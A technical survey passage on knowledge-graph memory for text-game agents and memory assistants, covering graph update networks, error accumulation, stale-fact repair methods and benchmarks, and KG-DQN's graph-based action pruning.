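In the sample transition, the agent walks from a backyard into a shed, and the correct answer has seven commands. Five contain only things the agent can read in the new description, such as add(toolbox, shed, in). The other two, add(shed, backyard, west_of) and delete(player, backyard, at), mention the backyard, which is not in the description, so a network that cannot read the previous graph has to guess the name.

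Zelinka and colleagues scored their networks in two ways. For the teacher-forced score, they gave the network the correct previous graph before each update and counted a command as right only if every word in it was right. For the free-run score, the network started each game with an empty graph and updated its own graph at every step. They then compared its final graph with the seen graph, triplet by triplet. The free-run score is closer to real play, where nobody gives the agent a correct graph.

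| What the network reads of the previous graph | Teacher-forced F1 | Free-run F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.832 | 0.434 |
| Nodes and edges, without relation labels | 0.928 | 0.664 |
| Nodes and edges, with separate weights for each relation | 0.965 | 0.645 |
| The same, plus the words of the relation labels | 0.962 | 0.697 |

The best network's score drops from 0.962 on single updates to 0.697 in free runs. If its precision and recall are about equal, about three in ten triplets in its final graph are wrong and three in ten true ones are missing. Giving the network the words of the relation labels makes no difference on single updates but adds 0.05 to the free-run score, presumably by helping it relate "east of" to "west of".

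Zelinka and colleagues have mixed evidence for their conclusion that relations are essential. The network with separate weights for each relation has a lower free-run score than the one that ignores relations. The comparison is also uneven, because they scored the networks that ignore relations against graphs with only one kind of edge, which are easier to reproduce.

Accuracy also depends on the command the agent typed. The network without a graph does badly on "go", for the reason the shed example shows. All four networks do relatively badly on "prepare meal", which turns the collected ingredients into a dish. The game's reply mentions the new meal but not the ingredients it used up. If the recipe called for the red apple and the potato, the correct update includes add(meal, inventory, in), delete(red apple, inventory, in) and delete(potato, inventory, in). To write the deletions, the network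 has to find the recipe in its graph and go through the ingredients one by one, which it has trouble doing even when the graph is correct. The mistake may not matter much for play, because in these games the player only has to eat the meal after preparing it, but it still lowers the free-run score, which depends on the final graph.

AriGraph's prompt would probably not solve this problem either. The new triplet "meal, is in, inventory" shares a node with "potato, is in, inventory", so the language model would see the old triplet. But the model has instructions to keep an old triplet when the new one is about a different thing. Changes that happen out of the agent's sight are even harder to track, since they produce no text.

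### How errors accumulate

Zelinka and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to accumulating errors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each update has a 3% chance of introducing an error, regardless of earlier updates. The chance that the graph is still perfect after 30 updates is then 0.97³⁰, or about 40%.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made a similar estimate for GPT-4 in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They gave it the complete state of a small text game and an action, and asked for the next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 predicted the new one correctly at most 59.9% of the time. They calculate that accuracy after ten steps would be 0.599¹⁰, or less than 1%, but they did not test ten steps in a row, since every test started from a correct state. GPT-4 was better at predicting the direct effects of an action (up to 77%) than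 effects that follow by themselves, such as a cup filling with water under a running tap (at most 50%).

Both calculations treat errors as independent and count a state with one error as completely wrong. In a real graph memory, one error can cause others. Suppose the agent is in the kitchen, and its graph still has the stale triplet "player, at, bedroom" next to the correct "player, at, kitchen". The agent then goes south to the pantry. If the generator uses the bedroom as the previous location, it writes add(pantry, bedroom, south_of) and delete(player, bedroom, at). This removes the stale triplet but creates three new errors: "pantry, south of, bedroom" is false, "pantry, south of, kitchen" is missing, and "player, at, kitchen" is now stale.

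Errors can also disappear, because the generator can add what it missed when the agent returns to a room and rereads the description. A single error lowers the F1 score only slightly. A graph of 43 triplets with one wrong and one missing still scores 0.98.

We can use Zelinka and colleagues' numbers to estimate roughly how far independent errors could explain their result. At 3.1 commands per step, 30 steps take 93 commands. If 3.8% of them were wrong, and each wrong command left one false and one missing triplet in a graph of 43, the final F1 would be about 0.92, compared with the measured 0.697.

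However, compounding errors can't explain the whole difference. The network that does not read its graph can't repeat or extend its earlier mistakes, yet it scored 0.434, below the 0.64 that the same estimate gives. One likely reason is that errors cluster in steps that add many new triplets at once, such as entering an unknown room, which an average over all steps hides. The games may also be longer than 30 steps.

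More recent models have done better over long sequences in simple worlds. *From Word to World* (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5 to imitate games by predicting the reply to each command. It then tested whether command sequences played through in the imitation still worked in the real game. The consistency ratio was 96% in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld (a set of science tasks) and 92% in TextWorld. In more open-ended environments the imitation drifted away from the real one, and the study concludes that models need regular real observations there. An agent with a graph memory receives a real observation at every step, although it covers only the agent's surroundings. The ratios are not comparable with a free-run F1, since a plan can succeed even if many of the facts in memory are wrong.

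Li and colleagues warn in their survey that accuracy on single steps does not guarantee reliability over long sequences. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that accumulated errors are one reason why an agent with a command generator of this type scored lower than their main agent, whose graph consists of continuous numbers.

### Objects with the same name

All the methods described so far identify a node by its name. *Constructing Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Interactive Text-based Games* (Yu, 2023) gives the example of a text that mentions an apple on a table and another apple on a chair. The obvious commands, add(apple, table, on) and add(apple, chair, on), create one node with two edges, so the graph contains a single apple in two places. Each triplet is true on its own, but the graph no longer shows how many apples there are.

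The confusion grows when the agent acts on one of two objects that share a node. If it takes the apple from the table, the update adds "apple, in, inventory" and deletes "apple, on, table", so the graph now has the same apple in the inventory and on the chair. Under Worldformer's one-place rule, the first apple would vanish from the graph as soon as the agent read about the second. AriGraph also names its nodes with plain text, so if a kitchen contained two brooms and the agent picked up one, the language model might delete the location of the other.

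Games written for human players usually, but not always, give objects distinct names. In one scene in Worldformer's data, from the game *Ztuu*, the player carries four candy bars. When the player refers to "candy", the game prompts the player to specify which bar. The correct graph for this scene lists the bars by brand, as in "you, have, Baby Rune", and has no triplet showing that a Baby Rune is candy.

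The same graph also splits one object into two nodes. The player's sword appears as "cheaply-made sword" in the inventory and as "sword" in the triplets about its attributes. A network trained on such graphs learns to reproduce the split, and a command that deletes an edge at one node leaves the other unchanged.

Language-model agents have a related problem when objects differ only in their attributes. *L3M+P* (2025) describes a system that stores the state of its environment as a graph and passes the triplets to a planning program. It notes that a language model may have trouble choosing the right object by name when objects are described by attributes.

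### Timestamped graph events

Yu's solution is to give every node a number and treat its name as a label. The network, called the Temporal Discrete Graph Updater (TDGU), writes events instead of commands. There are four kinds: adding a node, deleting a node, adding an edge and deleting an edge. Each event has a timestamp of two numbers, the game step and the event's position within that step, both counted from zero. The fifth event of the second game step therefore has the timestamp [1, 4]. If the text about the two apples appears at the start of a game, the correct events are these:

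| Timestamp | Event |
|---|---|
| [0, 0] | add node 0, "apple" |
| [0, 1] | add node 1, "table" |
| [0, 2] | add edge "on" from node 0 to node 1 |
| [0, 3] | add node 2, "apple" |
| [0, 4] | add node 3, "chair" |
| [0, 5] | add edge "on" from node 2 to node 3 |

When the agent takes the apple from the table, the network can delete the edge from node 0 to node 1 and leave node 2 unchanged.

For each event, the network chooses the type, source node, destination node and label in that order, and each choice depends on the earlier ones. The software applies every event immediately, so the next one can refer to a node that was just added. With Zelinka and colleagues' generator, the software applies the commands only after the network has written all of them. Yu argues that this makes the network prone to forgetting some of them.

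The network takes the timestamps as input for every node and edge. They help it tell apart nodes with the same label, and they let it learn that a new node usually belongs to one it added recently. For example, in a list of the things on a counter, the next item is probably on the counter too.

Yu compares TDGU with the Discrete Graph Updater (DGU), Adhikari and colleagues' version of the command generator, which Yu retrained on the same data as TDGU. The data are an updated version of Zelinka and colleagues' set, with ten random commands for every step of the solution instead of five. Yu's free-run score covers the first part of a solution followed by ten random commands, rather than a whole game, so the scores below are not comparable with Zelinka and colleagues' 0.697.

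| Network | Teacher-forced F1 | Free-run F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DGU (baseline) | 0.969 | 0.782 |
| TDGU | 0.916 | 0.849 |
| TDGU without time information | 0.912 | 0.797 |
| TDGU on data with repeated labels | not measurable | 0.823 |

With a correct graph as input, TDGU does worse than the baseline, DGU. Its teacher-forced score is 0.084 short of perfect, against 0.031 for DGU. But when each network has to work from its own graphs, TDGU's final graph is more accurate. The accuracy of the final graph depends on the number of mistakes per update, how much harm each mistake does later, and how well the network works with a graph that already contains mistakes. TDGU must be better in at least one of the last two respects, though the scores don't show which.

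Choosing between the two networks by their teacher-forced scores would mean picking the one that builds the worse graph. Zelinka and colleagues' results show a milder reversal. Their network with separate weights for each relation has the highest teacher-forced score, 0.965, but the network that also reads the relation labels scores 0.05 higher in free run.

Yu suggests that TDGU's teacher-forced score is lower because time information distracts the network when it has only one step to predict. But the version without time information scores no better (0.912), so the event format is a more likely cause. To record a new object, TDGU has to add a node with the right label and then choose the right pair of nodes for the edge, while DGU writes a single command.

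Time information seems to explain most of the gain in free run. Without it, TDGU is only 0.015 ahead of the baseline, and since Yu reports a single score for each version, a gap that small could be chance. In a sample graph from the version without time information, the network had trouble attaching nodes that share a label, such as the several "uncut" nodes, to the right food.

In the sample graphs, TDGU built a mostly correct graph from a description of a kitchen but labeled the room "livingroom" and left out a yellow apple. DGU labeled the room correctly, but it did not record that the fridge was closed and had trouble placing the food on the counter. TDGU's wrong label probably lowers its score more than it damages the memory. Every triplet that should mention the kitchen counts as an error, but later events refer to the node by its number, so the things in the room can stay attached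 to a single node.

TextWorld does not allow two objects with the same name in one game, so Yu created repeated labels for the test by splitting the names of colored foods. For example, "purple potato" became a node "potato" with an "is" edge to a node "purple", so a game could contain several nodes labeled "potato". TDGU scored 0.823 on these data, below its 0.849 on the original data but above the baseline's 0.782. To calculate the score, Yu had to merge each food with its color again, because plain triplets cannot represent two separate potatoes.

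This is an easier test than the two-apple example. The potatoes still differ in color, so the text always makes clear which one is involved. With two identical apples, the agent could tell them apart only by where they are and when it first read about them, and Yu did not test that case.

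## Stale facts and how agents repair them

An agent that takes the knife but keeps the triplet "knife, on, table" could have avoided this stale fact, because it typed the command that moved the knife. Other triplets go stale without any command or text that would prompt the agent to delete them.

### Causes of unnoticed change

Other characters can move things. In Zork, a thief wanders through the underground rooms and steals. According to the help text of Dungeon, an early version of Zork in the collection of the IF Archive, "he only takes things which you have seen". He therefore takes only objects whose places a careful agent has stored. He sometimes discards things he doesn't like, so a stolen object can turn up in a different room. The game usually prints nothing when he robs a room that the player has left.

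Even when the game reports a change, the text may omit details an agent needs. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) reproduces a Zork transcript in which the player enters the thief's hideaway and the treasures there suddenly vanish. The text doesn't name them, so the agent can't tell whether they include objects that its graph still places elsewhere.

An action can also change a distant room. Earlier in the same transcript, the player scares off a cyclops, who flees by knocking down a wall. The agent reads about the hole on its side of the wall. But in the living room of the white house, the cyclops also breaks through a wooden door that the game had described as nailed shut. Until the agent returns there, its graph may still contain "wooden door, is, nailed shut", and the agent won't consider the new shortcut.

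A stored conclusion can rest on a fact that has since changed. An agent that knows about the knife on the kitchen table may store "potato, can be sliced in, kitchen". If the knife disappears, this triplet becomes wrong too, although nothing has happened to the potato or the kitchen.

TextWorld's cooking games have no other characters, so only the agent's own commands make facts stale. For example, "prepare meal" uses up ingredients without mentioning them. Results from these games therefore probably understate how much stale facts matter in a game like Zork.

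### How one stale triplet ruins a plan

Suppose the example house also has a cook, and the agent's task is to slice the potato.

| Step | Event | Status of "knife, on, table" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent enters the kitchen and reads that a knife is on the table. | true, newly stored |
| 2 | The agent goes south to the pantry and takes the potato. | true |
| 3 | The cook puts the knife in a drawer in the bedroom. The game prints nothing. | stale |
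| 4 | The agent makes a plan: go north, take knife, slice potato. | stale, and the plan depends on it |
| 5 | The agent goes north. The game prints "You are in the kitchen. You see a table and a closed fridge." | stale |
| 6 | The agent types "take knife". The game prints "You can't see any such thing." | stale |

Neither of the last two replies removes the triplet. Extraction turns text into triplets about what is there, so the absence of a knife produces no triplet to replace the old one. If the agent plans again from the same graph, it gets the same plan. It also has no reason to search the bedroom, because its graph already lists a location for the knife. An agent that had never stored the location would look for the knife, so in this case a stale triplet does more harm than a missing one.

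The text in step 5 contains enough information for a repair. The agent could delete any stored object that a new description of the object's room doesn't mention. But this rule would also delete the red apple, which is still in the closed fridge. The rule would need exceptions for objects in closed containers and for games that shorten a room's description on later visits.

### Recognizing that a memory is out of date

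Most tests of outdated memory involve personal assistants rather than games. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark invalidates an earlier one without openly contradicting it. The two remarks appear within up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. In some scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute, such as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the change affects a different attribute, such as when a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The thief's stealing resembles the Seattle case, and the broken door in Zork resembles the cycling case.

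The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in total. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second relies on the old fact, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third mentions neither fact but requires the current one, such as a request for a commuting plan. In the table, the number before each slash is for scenarios about a single attribute, and the number after it is for scenarios about consequences.

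| System | Asked directly (%) | Old fact taken for granted (%) | Current fact needed (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
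| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models without a separate memory, usually recognizes an outdated fact when asked about it, but when a question assumes the fact, it mostly answers as if the fact were still true. This matters for game agents because stored plans make similar assumptions, such as "Take the knife from the table", which assumes the knife is there. Chao and colleagues did not test plans, so we don't know whether the effect is as strong with plans.

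LightMem, a memory system that stores and searches past conversations, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact was still true, yet 99% of its answers in those cases were wrong. The problem seems to arise in the step that writes new memories. When the new remark came in, the old one was among the three closest stored entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. AriGraph might make the same mistake, since its language model is prompted to keep an old triplet when in doubt.

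CUPMem, Chao and colleagues' own prototype, does more of the work when it writes to memory. For each old entry that a new remark might affect, a language model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current state as unknown. CUPMem also looks for affected entries in related areas, so after a house move it reconsiders the commute. It scores far higher than every other system on questions that assume the old fact is still true. It only equals Gemini 3.1 Pro on direct questions about a single attribute, and does worse than Gemini when the question mentions neither the old fact nor the new one.

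### The newest fact is stored but not used

A memory can contain the current fact and still return the old one. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed the errors of their graph memory on 110 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. The memory contained all the facts needed for the answers, but the system answered 72 of the questions incorrectly.

Eighteen of the questions were about facts that had changed, and the system got 13 of these wrong. In seven cases the current fact was not among the ten records the search returned. In four, it was more than two links away from the things mentioned in the question. In the remaining two, the search found everything and the language model still gave a wrong answer.

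One question asks how many issues of *National Geographic* the user has finished. The system answered three, from an old conversation that its search ranked first. A later conversation mentioning the fifth issue never reached the model. Another question asks how many stars the user needs for gold status in the Starbucks app. The search ranked the current figure, 120, first and the old one, 125, third, but the model answered 125.

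Better search doesn't necessarily solve the problem of stale facts. When Wang and colleagues put SAGE's search into three existing memory systems and trained it for one round, overall accuracy rose by 7.4 to 9.6 percentage points. But accuracy on changed facts fell from 76.7% to 73.4% in MemOS and from 89.7% to 86.0% in Memobase. It rose only in Zep, from 74.4% to 77.9%.

How far this applies to games depends on the size of the memory. The chat histories are about 115,000 tokens long, while an average cooking-game graph has only 43 triplets, which all fit in a prompt, so the agent doesn't need to search them. In a long game like Zork, the agent has to select triplets, and it can select an object's old location instead of its current one. The Starbucks error can happen in a game of any size, whenever the prompt contains both versions of a fact.

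### Conclusions that rest on changed facts

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm an outdated conclusion does after the agent has corrected the fact behind it. In the paper's simulation, a supply-chain assistant receives 24 facts, such as whether a port is open, and six of them are wrong. Language models answer yes-or-no questions from these facts and store their answers as new memories. Twenty steps after each wrong fact arrives, the software corrects it.

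On 462 questions asked after such corrections, accuracy was 0.907 when the old conclusion stayed in memory and 0.996 when the researchers removed it. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 0.991, so the harm came from what the conclusion said and not from the extra text. (In this report's terms the six facts were false rather than stale, but the repair is the same.)

The harm was greater in a second test, where the model had to look up one fact to know which fact to look up next. When an update had invalidated a stored intermediate answer, keeping that answer lowered accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 0.974 to 0.763 with a DeepSeek model. These figures come from only 38 questions. A route through a game is similar, since one wrong connection between rooms can make the rest of the route wrong. A game agent can avoid storing intermediate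 results by computing each route from the current triplets when it needs one.

### Validity times

One repair is to give each triplet a start time and an end time instead of deleting it. It works in three steps:

1. When the agent reads that the knife is on the table at step 1, it stores "knife, on, table" with start time 1 and no end time.
2. When it later finds the knife in the bedroom drawer, say at step 12, it sets the end time of the old triplet to 12 and stores "knife, in, drawer" with start time 12.
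3. When it plans, it uses only triplets without an end time.

Zep, one of the systems in the STALE table, is a graph memory with validity times, yet it scored lower than GPT-4o mini without any memory system. An end time only helps if the system detects that the old fact has ended. In the example, the cook moved the knife at step 3, so the triplet was stale for nine steps but still had no end time. The agent could also record when it last confirmed each fact and trust old sightings less, at least for objects that others can move. Room layout doesn't need this caution.

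P-Mem, the memory system in *MoM* (2026), records when one of a user's statements replaces another and removes the replaced statement from search results. On LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, this lowered the share of outdated answers from 19.6% to 5.4% when the history contained only relevant conversations, and from 23.6% to 10.9% when it also contained many irrelevant ones.

The same step caused errors when the researchers applied it to the whole benchmark. To answer how many films a user has watched, the system has to add up several statements, but it treated each new film as an update that replaced the last one. Accuracy on such counting questions fell to 15.2%. A game agent that collects several apples or coins could make the same mistake.

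Keeping old facts can also help an agent answer questions about the past. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared their memory system, which keeps old text and marks it as outdated, with one in which a language model rewrites outdated memories in place. Their system answered all the questions about the past correctly, while the rewriting system answered only 42%. The gain would probably be smaller in games, where most tasks depend on the present state. An agent could still use an old location as a clue, for example to work out that a thief has been in a room.

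### Cascading invalidation

Validity times apply to one fact at a time. To correct the conclusions as well, the memory needs links from each conclusion to the facts it rests on. In the example house, "knife, on, table" supports "potato, can be sliced in, kitchen", and the plan to slice the potato in the kitchen uses that conclusion. If the agent later finds the knife in the drawer, PACMI would handle the change as follows:

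1. A language model compares the new fact with up to six stored memories and classifies each pair, for example as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. "Knife, in, drawer" updates "knife, on, table", so the software marks the old triplet as superseded.
2. The software follows the links from that triplet. It marks the conclusion about the potato as needing verification and the plan as historical only.
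3. All other memories stay active, even "table, in, kitchen", which also mentions the table.
4. For questions about the present, the search favors active memories. For questions about the past, it favors outdated ones.
5. Before the system answers, a language model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If so, the software adds both the old fact and the current one to the prompt.

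On 300 questions about 100 short cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly, against 90% for the best alternative. Most of the gain came from the last step, and removing it lowered accuracy to 83%. Removing the cascade only raised errors from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and the prompt had room for five entries, so the prompt nearly always included the new fact anyway. The cascade might matter more with a larger memory. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links by hand, so they did not test how well a system could find them. PACMI made 400 extra model calls over the whole test, compared with 100 for each alternative that made extra calls.

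StateGraph (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*) has to find the links between statements itself. It collects candidate pairs from cues such as a shared task or the word "because", then uses a language model to judge whether the second statement in each pair would still hold if the first no longer did. If it would not, the link is strict. If the first statement only lends some support, or other evidence would be enough to support the second, the link is weak.

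When a fact changes, StateGraph marks a strictly dependent conclusion as outdated only if nothing else supports it. For example, "potato, can be sliced in, kitchen" remains valid if the agent has since found a second knife in the kitchen. A weakly dependent conclusion without other support becomes uncertain.

Wang and colleagues tested how well systems found the conclusions that a change had invalidated, using 50 cases they wrote themselves. StateGraph reached an F1 of 79.5%, against 64.3% for their reimplementation of CUPMem. For conclusions three or more links away from the change, the scores were 75.1% and 49.1%. Removing the check on candidate links raised the rate of wrongly invalidated memories from 5.2% to 19.0%. The first stage found only 62.5% of the true links, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

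StateGraph used 12,500 tokens and 92 seconds per case. CUPMem used 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds, and a plain search used 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds. If each game step took 92 seconds, a 100-step game would take more than two and a half hours. An agent could reduce that time by running the cascade only when a new observation conflicts with a stored triplet.

The memory doesn't need to link a conclusion to every fact that supports it. If the kitchen has both a knife and a cleaver, and either can slice the potato, a link to the cleaver alone is enough, because the potato can be sliced as long as the cleaver is there. If the cleaver disappears, the agent checks the conclusion again and finds the knife. Chae and colleagues call such a sufficient set of facts a certificate. In their longest chains of conclusions, the links recorded by a language model reached only half of the conclusions downstream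 of a changed fact, but 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. Across all chain lengths, the same number of random links reached about two thirds of the wrong ones.

However, recording links with a language model took about 100,000 tokens per episode with one model and 12,500 with a cheaper one, and saved only 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. Logging the links by rule took 1.8 milliseconds and 384 bytes. Game agents could often use rules for this, since software that derives a conclusion from triplets can log which triplets it used.

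Cascades probably help game agents less than assistants, because most triplets in a game graph come straight from the text and don't depend on other triplets. Dependency links matter for agents that store hypotheses or long plans.

### Predicted and observed changes

An agent can also create wrong triplets by recording what it expects an action to do. If it adds "knife, in, inventory" and deletes "knife, on, table" as soon as it types "take knife", and the game replies that the agent's hands are full, both changes are wrong.

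*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes E-Ledger, a system for office software that keeps expectations separate from observations. One language model proposes an action and predicts its effect. After the software replies, another model updates the record of the current state, using only the reply and known rules about side effects, and notes the evidence for each change. A mismatch between the prediction and the reply can reveal a gap in the agent's knowledge.

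Some effects of an action never appear in the environment's reply. In one of the paper's examples, assigning a device to an employee also changes the device's priority without any message, and a later transfer breaks company policy. When an unexplained change shows up later in a run, E-Ledger's training procedure proposes a rule that could have caused it, tests the rule in a fresh copy of the environment, and stores it if the evidence supports it. On a benchmark of office tasks, the system's rate of safely completed tasks was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. Gao and colleagues report that it also does well in ScienceWorld, the set of text-based science tasks.

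This method suits games because an agent can restart a game and repeat an action to see its effects. The agent could learn, for example, that scaring off the cyclops opens the living-room door. The method would help less with the thief, who moves whether or not the player does anything.

### Checking a fact before acting on it

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tests outdated memory in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of which are deadly holes. The agent starts with one stored statement per cell, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Before play begins, Sun and Zhang turn some safe cells into holes and some holes into safe cells, leaving about 14% of the statements outdated. The agent sees the whole current grid at every step, so it can always check its memory. Each entry in the table gives the share of 250 games in which the agent died.

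| Memory | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6-Plus | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 30.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| All statements, unchecked | 74.4% | 49.6% | 12.0% | 21.6% |
| Checked once, all together | 66.0% | 34.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Checked in groups of ten | 31.6% | 31.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With unchecked memory, all four models died more often than with no memory. GPT-4o's fatal games lasted 8.5 steps on average and its successful ones 14.5, which suggests that it walked straight into holes that its memory listed as safe. In the checked versions, a language model first compares the statements with the current grid and removes those that no longer match it. Checking the statements in groups of ten prevented most of GPT-4o's extra deaths and took seven model calls for the 64 statements.

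The FrozenLake finding that agents are safest without a memory does not carry over to text games. A FrozenLake agent sees everything, so a correct memory adds nothing and an outdated one can only mislead, whereas a text-game agent without a memory knows nothing about the rooms it has left. A language model may follow a stored statement even when the current text contradicts it, and that finding probably does carry over.

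An agent in a text game can check stored facts only against what it sees. It cannot verify "knife, on, table" from the pantry, but when it enters the kitchen, it can compare its stored triplets about that room with the new description before choosing its next command. At step 5 of the example, it would then remove the triplet, leaving the knife with no known location. The plan would fail one step earlier, and the agent would have a reason to search the other rooms. Checking facts that the description leaves out, such as the contents of the closed fridge, takes at least one extra command.

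## Choosing actions with the graph

A player who knows that a knife lies on the kitchen table still has to type a command the game accepts. Zork I recognizes 697 words, and most of the billions of commands they can form are gibberish. Researchers therefore use templates, command patterns from the game's parser such as "take ___" and "put ___ on ___". Zork I has 237 templates with at most two blanks each. If any of the 697 words can fill a blank, there are up to 237 × 697², or about 115 million, template commands at every step.

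Very few of the commands a player can type in a text-based game do anything. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (Ryu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 commands that change the game's state at one moment in the kitchen of Zork's white house. Jericho can find these valid commands by trying out candidates and restoring the game after each one, but an ordinary player has no such list. An agent with a graph memory can instead narrow its choices by setting aside commands about objects that are not in its graph, because players can rarely do anything with an object they have never come across.

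### Ranking commands by the graph

KG-DQN, Ammanabrolu and Riedl's 2018 agent, starts from a list of all the commands that the game's parser accepts. The list has 143 commands in their ten-room games and 562 in their twenty-room games. After each update of the graph, the software scores every command by two rules:

- The command gets one point for each of its objects that is in the graph.
- It gets one more point if the graph has a directed path between its two objects, meaning a chain of edges that all point the same way.

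The software keeps the k commands with the highest scores. The table below applies the rules to the example house, just after the agent has entered the kitchen and stored the six triplets of the seen graph.

| Command | Objects in the graph | Path between the objects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| put knife on table | knife, table | yes | 3 |
| put knife in fridge | knife, fridge | no | 2 |
| slice potato with knife | knife | no | 1 |

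Ranking the potato command last makes sense, because the potato is in a room that the agent has not visited. But the top command is useless, since the knife is already on the table. The rules give points for familiar objects regardless of the verb, so "slice fridge with knife" would also score 2. Commands that name more objects can also score higher. "Open fridge" can't score more than 1, and "go south" scores 0 because it has no object.

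Suppose the agent now takes the knife, goes south and reads about the potato. If it stores "potato, in, pantry", the score of "slice potato with knife" rises to 2. If it misses that triplet, the score stays at 1, and the command may drop off the list even though the agent has the knife and is next to the potato. A false triplet does less damage. "Knife, in, fridge" would create a path and raise "put knife in fridge" to 3, which wastes one place on the list. Stale triplets have the same effect.

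Pruning could remove a command the agent needs, so Ammanabrolu and Riedl gave KG-DQN a second exploration rate. Like other agents of its type, KG-DQN usually chooses the command with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε₁ it chooses at random. It then draws from the full list of commands with probability ε₂ and from the pruned list otherwise.

This keeps every command possible, but finding a particular one can take a long time. With invented rates of ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.5, the agent draws from the full list on 5% of its steps. In a twenty-room game, a particular command then comes up about once in 11,000 steps, and the agent must also be in the right room. It is also unclear whether the agent can later choose that command deliberately. The paper's description of the network suggests that the network estimates values only for commands on the pruned list, while the pseudocode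 suggests that it estimates them for all commands.

### Turning a graph into a vector

To estimate the value of a command, the neural network needs the graph as a vector of fixed length, however many triplets the graph has. KG-DQN uses graph attention, a technique in which each node gathers information from nearby nodes in proportions that the network learns. It has three steps:

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(p · W(hᵢ ⊕ hⱼ))

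αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(eᵢₗ)

g = f(W_g [σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾hⱼ) ⊕ σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ⁽²⁾ W⁽²⁾hⱼ)] + b_g)

- hᵢ is the vector of node i, the average of the word vectors for the words in its name. The vector for "red apple" lies halfway between those for "red" and "apple".
- The sign ⊕ joins two vectors end to end.
- W is a matrix of learned weights, and p is a learned vector that reduces the result to a single number.
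- LeakyReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones.
- eᵢⱼ is the raw score for how much node i should take from node j.
- αᵢⱼ is the same score turned into a share. The sum over l covers all the nodes in the neighborhood of i, which in KG-DQN extends three edges out, so the shares add up to 1.
- The superscripts (1) and (2) mark two attention heads. Each head has its own weights, so the two can learn to pick out different things.
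- σ and f are fixed nonlinear functions, and W_g and b_g are the learned weights of the last layer.
- g is the vector for the whole graph.

For example, suppose the node "kitchen" has three neighbors, "table", "fridge" and "bedroom", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The second formula turns these into shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new vector for "kitchen" consists mostly of information about the table.

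The network then combines g with a vector for the latest text into a state vector s. A separate part turns each command into a vector a, and the network estimates the command's value as s · a. Training adjusts all the weights, including those that set the attention shares, so that these estimates match the rewards the agent receives.

KG-DQN does not use the relation labels, but its successor KG-A2C averages the words of a node's incoming relations into hᵢ. The triplet "knife, on, table" then adds the word "on" to the node "table". The node still doesn't record which object each relation belongs to. If the graph also contains "apple, under, table", the node "table" contains both "on" and "under", and it would look the same if the knife were under the table and the apple on it.

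### KG-DQN's experiment

Ammanabrolu and Riedl tested KG-DQN on TextWorld games set in a house. The small games have 10 rooms and 20 objects, and the shortest solution takes 5 commands. The large games have 20 rooms and 40 objects, and the shortest solution takes 10. An agent earned a point for every command that brought it closer to the goal and lost one for every command that took it further away. It did not receive the quest instructions, so it had to find the goal by trial and error. Human players who also lacked the instructions never completed a quest. On average, they quit after 184 steps in the small games and 190 in the large ones.

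Ammanabrolu and Riedl had pre-trained part of the network on other games of the same type to predict a perfect player's next command. They compared KG-DQN with versions that lacked this pre-training or the pruning, and with LSTM-DQN, an older agent that reads only the current text and has no graph. The table shows the average number of steps to finish a quest after training.

| Agent | Small games | Large games |
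|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 319.8 | 2,054.8 |
| LSTM-DQN | 72.4 | 260.3 |
| KG-DQN without pruning | 131.7 | not tested |
| KG-DQN without pre-training | 97.3 | 340 |
| KG-DQN, complete | 73.7 | 265.9 |

The complete KG-DQN learned faster than LSTM-DQN, the best baseline. On the small games it reached the highest reward about 40% sooner. On the large games no agent reached the highest reward, and LSTM-DQN needed more than 300 episodes to catch up with KG-DQN. But once trained, the two agents finished quests in about the same number of steps, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.199).

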